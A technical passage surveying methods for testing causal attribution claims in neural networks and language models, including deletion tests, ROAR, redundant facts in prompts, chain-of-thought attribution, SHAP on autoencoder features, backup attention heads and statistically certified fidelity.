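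| Test | With erratic behaviour | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion | 0.02 | 0.42 |
| Deletion | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.65 | 0.81 |

The insertion test was useless for choosing a method when the erratic behaviour was present, and was still a weak guide when it was absent. Sensitivity-n, which removes random sets of features instead of following one path, did best in both cases.

### Retraining after deletion

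In 2019 Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain") to deal with unfamiliar inputs. The researcher deletes the highest-scoring features from every example, trains a new network on the altered data, and measures how much accuracy falls. Because the new network was trained on inputs with the same gaps, a fall in accuracy is much less likely to occur just because the gaps are unfamiliar.

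Retraining also means that ROAR measures a different network from the one being explained. In the bank's pool, guarantor and high income always go together. Suppose a method correctly identifies the guarantor as the feature the original network mainly relies on. Deleting that feature and retraining would produce a network that uses income instead and makes the same decisions for everyone in the pool. ROAR would score the method poorly because accuracy would not fall.

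The test shows whether the remaining features still contain enough information for some network to do the task. This helps someone decide which data to collect, but it is poor evidence about what caused the original network's decision. ROAR is still used to compare methods. *AGOP-IxG*, for example, uses it with a ranking of features across a whole table of data, which does not assess any one run separately.

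### From built networks to trained ones

Many attribution methods are supposed to work for any network of a given kind. Zhang and colleagues argue that one failure refutes that claim, while a pass proves much less, since the method may fail on another network. This reasoning is sound, but a method that fails on a colour-counting network might still work on every network that anyone deploys. Zhang and colleagues looked for the same faults in VGG16, a standard trained image classifier, and found maps with similar patterns, such as mixed signs on neighbouring pixels of one object. The true causes in VGG16 are unknown, so these maps are evidence of the same faults but don't confirm them.

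In the trained networks of the formula benchmark, the divergence for Shapley values almost doubled as the number of variables rose from 3 to 10, in both families of formulae, while the divergence for the gradient hardly changed. A ranking of methods from tiny networks may therefore not hold for larger ones. Ten variables are still very few, but calculating responsibility exhaustively soon becomes impractical beyond that.

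Networks trained in the same way can also differ. The fly model has 50 versions with the same wiring and training task. When Dhawan silenced two groups of motion-detecting cells, 40 versions largely lost the ability to detect direction, two kept most of it, and the rest fell in between. A separate search for a small set of cell types that would preserve the tuning of those motion detectors succeeded in 25 of the 50 versions. Even a complete set of interventions on one trained network can therefore give the wrong causes for another with the same design.

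A good benchmark result is most relevant when the method is used with the same intervention, on a network whose features interact as they do in the test networks. A bank whose model combines income and credit record the way the loan network does should give little weight to a method's success in tests on sums. It would learn more from tests on formulae with AND and OR, and more still from interventions on its own model.

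## Testing causal claims in networks too large to enumerate

Nobody can run a language model on every configuration of a long prompt. Even deleting each pair of tokens in turn from a 10,000-token prompt would take almost 50 million runs. A causal claim about such a network therefore rests on a small sample of the possible interventions.

Language models add other difficulties. Prompts often state a fact more than once, so removing one copy may not change the output. Models usually sample their replies at random, so the same prompt can give different outputs. Many claims are also about directions in the network's hidden activations rather than input tokens.

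### Two sentences with the same information

Consider the prompt "The meeting has moved to Thursday. Anna will bring the slides. Remember that we now meet on Thursday. The meeting is on". Suppose a model gives the next word "Thursday" these probabilities:

| Deleted text | Probability of "Thursday" | Drop in log probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.98 | |
| "The meeting has moved to Thursday." | 0.97 | 0.01 |
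| "Remember that we now meet on Thursday." | 0.97 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.20 | 1.59 |

This is overdetermination, as in run A of the loan network. Each sentence scores almost 0 when deleted alone but has a Shapley value of about 0.8. Under the modified Halpern–Pearl definition, the two sentences are a cause of the answer only as a pair.

A score designed to ignore repetition does not solve the problem. In *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models*, Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues (2026) score each passage by the information it adds about the output beyond the rest of the prompt. They give the example of a walker who hears the same directions from two people, and argue that the first speaker should get most of the credit. But they also prove that exact duplicates both score 0 under their formula. They state that adding a redundant passage leaves the other scores unchanged,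 which cannot hold if the new passage copies one that had a positive score, because that score would drop to 0.

*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), which compares passages in the prompt with the knowledge stored in a model's weights, contains a rule with a similar weakness. If no single deletion lowers the probability of the response, the rule counts the whole response as stored knowledge. This could be wrong when the prompt contains two perfect copies of a fact.

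### Repeated facts in real documents

*One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) measured how often facts needed to answer a question are repeated in long documents with charts and tables. For 19.5% of the test questions in one benchmark, a required fact also appeared outside the location marked as its source. Copies were most common in financial reports, which often give the same figure in several statements. A language model did the annotation, and two people checked a sample of 60 questions.

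The researchers then took questions that a model had answered correctly and masked either the marked source or every known copy.

| Model | Questions | Still correct with marked source masked | Still correct with all copies masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86% | 31% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 77% | 31% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 94% | 53% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76% | 20% |

Between 41% and 56% of the answers persisted under the single mask but not under the group mask. The samples are small, but the difference between the masks is large for every model. Some answers persisted even under the group mask, perhaps because the model had already learned the fact, guessed it or used an unmarked copy.

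Yuan and colleagues distinguish three questions that are often confused in masking tests: whether the answer requires a particular region, whether it depends on the fact, and which copy of the fact the model read. Masking one region answers the first question, and masking every copy answers the second. No combination of masks answers the third, just as the input-output table could not distinguish the two loan networks.

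### Finding groups with fewer runs

Testing single deletions need not take one run per token. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all of these effects with a number of runs that does not grow with the prompt. They give each token a weight from 0 (present) to 1 (removed), and use derivatives at the full prompt to predict the output when one weight is 1. For the tokens with the least certain predictions, they carry out the deletion itself. For an error of about ε, the number of runs is proportional to

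√ln(1/ε) / ε.

Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one because it also computes higher derivatives. The guarantee assumes that the higher-order terms of the output's Taylor expansion shrink fast enough, and measurements on a small language model were consistent with this. Even a perfect estimate of the effect of deleting one Thursday sentence alone would be 0.01 for each sentence. The method can also score groups of tokens if the researcher divides the prompt into groups beforehand.

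Choosing which sentences to delete together is the hard part. One method deletes each half of the prompt in turn, then keeps dividing whichever half changes the output when deleted. If the two copies lie in different halves, neither deletion has any effect and the search stops at once. Deleting each sentence with probability 1/2 avoids this problem. It removes both copies in a quarter of trials, so sixteen trials miss the pair only about 1% of the time. Five copies require about 145 trials for the same miss rate. But each trial also removes about half of the other sentences, so a changed output may have another cause.

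Some methods therefore fit a model with interaction terms to many such trials. *SPEX* (2025) does this to find combinations of documents that a language model used to answer a question. According to *ProxySPEX* (2025), SPEX works for up to about 1,000 features but needs about 20,000 runs. ProxySPEX needs fewer because it relies on its developers' observation that, in language models, smaller subsets of interacting features usually have effects too. The Thursday sentences fit this pattern, since each matters by itself when the other is missing. ProxySPEX would be more likely to miss a combination whose smaller subsets have no effect.

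### Outputs that involve a random draw

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and software then draws one. A researcher can measure how deleting a sentence from the input changes these probabilities without drawing any tokens. But whether a particular reply would have been different without that sentence also depends on the draws.

*Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (2024) treat the random noise as part of the causal model and reuse it after the intervention. In both papers, the software adds a random number to each token's log probability and picks the token with the largest total. For example, if "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" has 0.4, and their random numbers are 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are −0.41 and −0.02, so the reply is "no". If deleting a sentence changes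 the probabilities to 0.7 and 0.3, the same random numbers give totals of −0.26 and −0.30, and the reply becomes "yes".

So the deleted sentence was a but-for cause of this "no", although a fresh draw without it would still give "no" 30% of the time. Other sampling procedures can produce the same probabilities but a different answer here, so any such claim should include the procedure used. A simpler approach is to keep the reply fixed and measure how its log probability changes when the sentence is deleted.

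### Steps in a chain of thought

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (June 2026), Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues apply this approach to chains of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. They divide the question, the reasoning and the answer into units, such as sentences or steps. They then delete one unit, run the model on the remaining text, and record the change in the log probability of every later unit, averaged over its tokens. The model generates no new text, so the results do not show how its reasoning would have continued without the deleted unit.

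Their method, AttriCoT, then fits an equation for each output unit t:

log probability of t = constant + Σ w_i · (1 if earlier unit i is present, 0 if not).

The weight w_i is unit i's score. When we delete only one unit at a time and leave out the optional penalty on large weights, w_i is the drop that deleting unit i causes.

The researchers compared AttriCoT with three alternatives. Thought Anchors also masks one sentence at a time but measures how far the probabilities of all possible tokens shift. The other two asked language models to rank the steps, or set attention weights to zero inside the model. They judged each ranking by a deletion curve for the top 20% of units, using the area under the curve of lost log probability, so a larger area is better. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the areas for four reasoning models were:

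| Method | DS-Llama-8B | DS-Qwen-14B | DS-Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttriCoT, single deletions | 231.0 | 216.7 | 138.6 | 166.6 |
| AttriCoT with random pairs added | 232.4 | 218.6 | 139.7 | 168.0 |
| Thought Anchors (better version) | 195.6 | 181.8 | 123.4 | 161.3 |
| Ranking by a language model (best version) | 135.8 | 153.5 | 62.1 | 72.1 |
| Attention weights set to zero (better version) | 107.1 | 111.4 | 65.7 | 58.3 |

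AttriCoT also beat Thought Anchors on four other datasets, except with Qwen3-8B on ZebraLogic's logic puzzles, where it scored 291.7 against 292.4, a difference well within the margin of error.

The test favours AttriCoT over Thought Anchors because it measures the same drop in log probability that AttriCoT uses for its scores. The weak results for ranking by language models are more informative. When DS-Llama-8B ranked its own steps, its best area was 107.3, less than half of AttriCoT's. A model's ranking of its own steps therefore seems to be a poor substitute for deleting them.

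Adding random pairs of deletions doubled the computation and improved the GSM8K areas by less than 1%. Redundancy could still be common. A trace of 100 units has 4,950 pairs, so 100 random pairs have only about a 2% chance of including any particular one, and the equation has no interaction term. If a trace states an intermediate result twice, both versions of AttriCoT are likely to underestimate its importance. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that linear equations and single deletions limit the method.

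### SHAP scores for internal features

A sparse autoencoder is an additional network that rewrites a layer's hidden values as a combination of many directions, called features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers usually label a feature from the texts that activate it most, but those texts don't show what the feature does to the output.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (October 2026) compares attribution scores for autoencoder features with the effects of intervening on those features. The researchers used GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model, and an autoencoder with 32,768 features for its seventh layer. They trained small classifiers to judge from these features whether a sentence from a film review was positive. They then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to a classifier's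 output.

To check the scores, the researchers changed the features inside GPT-2 through ablation, which sets a feature's activity to zero, and steering, which adds a chosen amount to it. After each change, they measured GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. They compared the result with an unedited run through the autoencoder, since the autoencoder reproduces the hidden values imperfectly.

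For the classifier with a hidden layer, the scores and the effects of steering had these rank correlations across 116 features:

| Method | Size of score with size of effect | Signed score with signed effect |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 | −0.03 |

Only the two correlations of 0.28 remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and none of the methods predicted the direction of the effect. Yet the three methods correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that any of them identifies the causes.

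Among active features, SHAP scores for an individual sentence predicted the direction of ablation's effect in that sentence better than scores averaged over many sentences did (0.09 against −0.44). The averaged scores predicted the size of the effect better (0.37 against 0.08).

The researchers also edited sentences to control where the sentiment came from. When they appended a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP identified the features whose activity had changed, with an AUROC of 0.79. When they deleted a sentence's only sentiment word, the AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. They suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features.

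The low correlations don't prove that the SHAP scores were wrong about the classifiers, because the interventions were measured on GPT-2. GPT-2 may use the features differently, and then even a perfect explanation of a classifier would explain GPT-2 poorly. The study also covers only one model, one layer and one task.

### Backup components and counterweights

Redundancy also occurs among a network's internal components, as Mueller argued. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) study it in a well-known GPT-2 Small task. After "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that carry information from one token to another, help write the name. Removing all three lowers the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" by only 0.28, from 2.57, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing the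 backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues prove that a fully dormant backup can have the same score as an irrelevant component on every measure that scores components individually in the intact network. They propose measuring each component's effect twice, with the main components present and with them removed, and ranking components by the increase. In run A of the loan network, income has an effect of 0 with the guarantor present and 1 with it removed, so the increase is 1. In GPT-2 Small, this ranking identified the backup heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best score from the intact network. But the researcher has to know the main components in advance.

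Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, doubt that anything dormant switches on. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and varied the signal in one or two neurons that carry much of the verdict. Let λ be 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the reversed signal. For most of the later components they examined, the contribution to the verdict followed a straight line:

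contribution = own part + γλ.

Of 81 components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from 0, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call the components with negative slopes counterweights. These components counteract the signal in the intact network, and they counteract it less when the signal weakens. Apparent repair may therefore be a loss of this existing counteraction.

The distinction affects the causal claim because a dormant backup has no effect in the intact run, while a counterweight may already push against the output. We cannot distinguish them with a single ablation, but we can by intervening at several strengths. The lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the results at two others fairly well. However, the researchers claim the linear fit only between −1 and 1, and their evidence comes from the true-or-false task and the names task.

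### Matryoshka attribution

Instead of measuring components one by one, *Matryoshka attribution* (September 2026) learns an order of importance by training on interventions. Each training example pairs an input with a contrasting one that has a different correct answer. The method gives every component a score and repeats these steps:

1. Choose at random how many components, k, to keep.
2. Turn the scores into weights between 0 and 1 that add up to k, with larger weights for higher scores.
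3. Set each component to weight × (its normal value) + (1 − weight) × (its value on the contrasting input).
4. Run the model and adjust the scores to make the original answer more likely.

Because k keeps changing, the scores have to work for both small and large sets. The sets nest inside one another like Russian dolls, which gives the method its name.

The final check is an insertion curve for internal components. The researchers keep the k highest-ranked components, fully replace the values of all the others with their values from the contrasting input, and measure how much of the model's preference for the original answer remains.

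The method's first training gradient is a version of gradient times input, and its expected scores after one simple training step are a version of integrated gradients. Further training lets the scores reflect the effects of changing many components together. On the hidden test set of the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, the method scored 5.6, against 1.95 for the next best entry. It also beat the gradient methods the researchers tried in their own tests. Its rankings differed from those of the weaker gradient methods mainly for the blocks that process each token separately, and hardly at all for attention heads.

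The size of the lead should be interpreted cautiously because the benchmark's score has no upper limit. Keeping only some components can raise the score by making the preference stronger than in the intact model. The researchers therefore added a measure that checks only whether the original answer is still preferred and gives more weight to small sets of components. On that measure, integrated gradients sometimes scored slightly higher.

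The training objective also affects which causes rank highly. In run A of the loan network, with zeros as the contrasting input, keeping only the guarantor preserves the approval. The guarantor therefore ranks first, and income and record add nothing after that, although they form a second route to approval. A high rank supports the claim that the leading components are enough to preserve the answer, but a component with a low rank may still matter as a backup. The scores also apply to a whole set of examples, so they cannot establish the actual causes in one run.

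### Certified Interventional Fidelity

All these tests use a sample of inputs and interventions, so their results are uncertain. Certified Interventional Fidelity, which Asiaee published in July 2026, adds a statistical guarantee to such results. The researcher first states a distribution D of inputs, a distribution Π of interventions and a score Y between 0 and 1. Y might record whether an intervention changed the answer. The target is

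θ = the average of Y when the input comes from D and the intervention from Π.

If the number of tests is fixed in advance, Hoeffding's inequality applies as before, with a margin of 0.05 after 738 tests. But researchers often check the results along the way and stop when they look convincing, which invalidates that margin. Asiaee uses confidence sequences, which stay valid however often someone looks. The simplest has the margin

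b_n = √(ln(2/δ_n) / (2n)), where δ_n = 6δ/(π²n²),

after n tests, with δ = 0.05 for 95% confidence. After 738 tests the margin is 0.11, about twice as wide, which is the price of being allowed to stop at any time.

A more elaborate sequence accounts for how much the scores vary, and needs far fewer tests when they vary little. In one experiment, restoring 13 attention heads recovered an average of 97% of GPT-2 Small's normal behaviour on the task with the names. Certifying that the true average was at least 90% took 102 tests with this sequence and 1,875 with the simple one.

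The researcher may also concentrate on interventions that seem likely to reveal failures. To keep the target the same, each result receives the weight

Π(intervention) / q(intervention),

where q is the probability with which the researcher actually chose it. Mixing the focused choices with ordinary draws from Π keeps these weights from becoming too large. When someone tests many components and reports the best one, the simplest correction is to divide the permitted error δ by the number of components.

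The guarantee applies only to the stated distributions and score. Asiaee compared an image classifier with a smaller version that kept half the units of one layer, while swapping hidden values between images. The two networks agreed in 99% of tests when each retained unit was swapped with probability 0.1, but in only 69% when the probability was 0.5, so neither figure measures the smaller network's fidelity in general. The method also cannot show whether the score measures the right thing, whether Π contains the group of components that would reveal a redundant cause, or whether rare failures occur despite a high average.

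### A procedure for partial tests

Suppose a shop's assistant has a refund rule in its instructions and again in a policy document, and an auditor wants to know whether its answers depend on the rule. The auditor can proceed as follows:

1. Define the intervention and the outcome. Here the auditor deletes text and records whether the decision on the refund changes. The model always picks its most probable token, so a changed decision cannot be due to a random draw.
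2. State the distribution. The auditor draws 738 conversations at random from last month's refund requests and fixes that number in advance.
3. Delete each copy of the rule by itself.
4. Delete all known copies together, after searching the prompt for paraphrases as well as exact matches. A few random group deletions can reveal copies that the search missed.
5. Delete unrelated text of the same length as a control.
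6. Report an interval for every rate, widened to allow for the number of rates.

With four rates, the margin is √(ln(8/0.05) / (2 × 738)), or about 6 percentage points. The results might look like this:

| Deleted text | Decisions changed | 95% interval for all four rates together |
|---|---|---|
| Rule in the instructions | 12% | 6–18% |
| Rule in the policy document | 9% | 3–15% |
| Both | 71% | 65–77% |
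| Unrelated text | 4% | 0–10% |

The auditor can then claim that removing both copies of the rule would change between 65% and 77% of decisions on requests like last month's. Deleting only one copy at a time would have suggested that the rule rarely mattered. If the assistant still followed the rule in the remaining cases, the auditor would have to find out whether it had another copy, knew the rule from training, or would have made the same decision without any rule.
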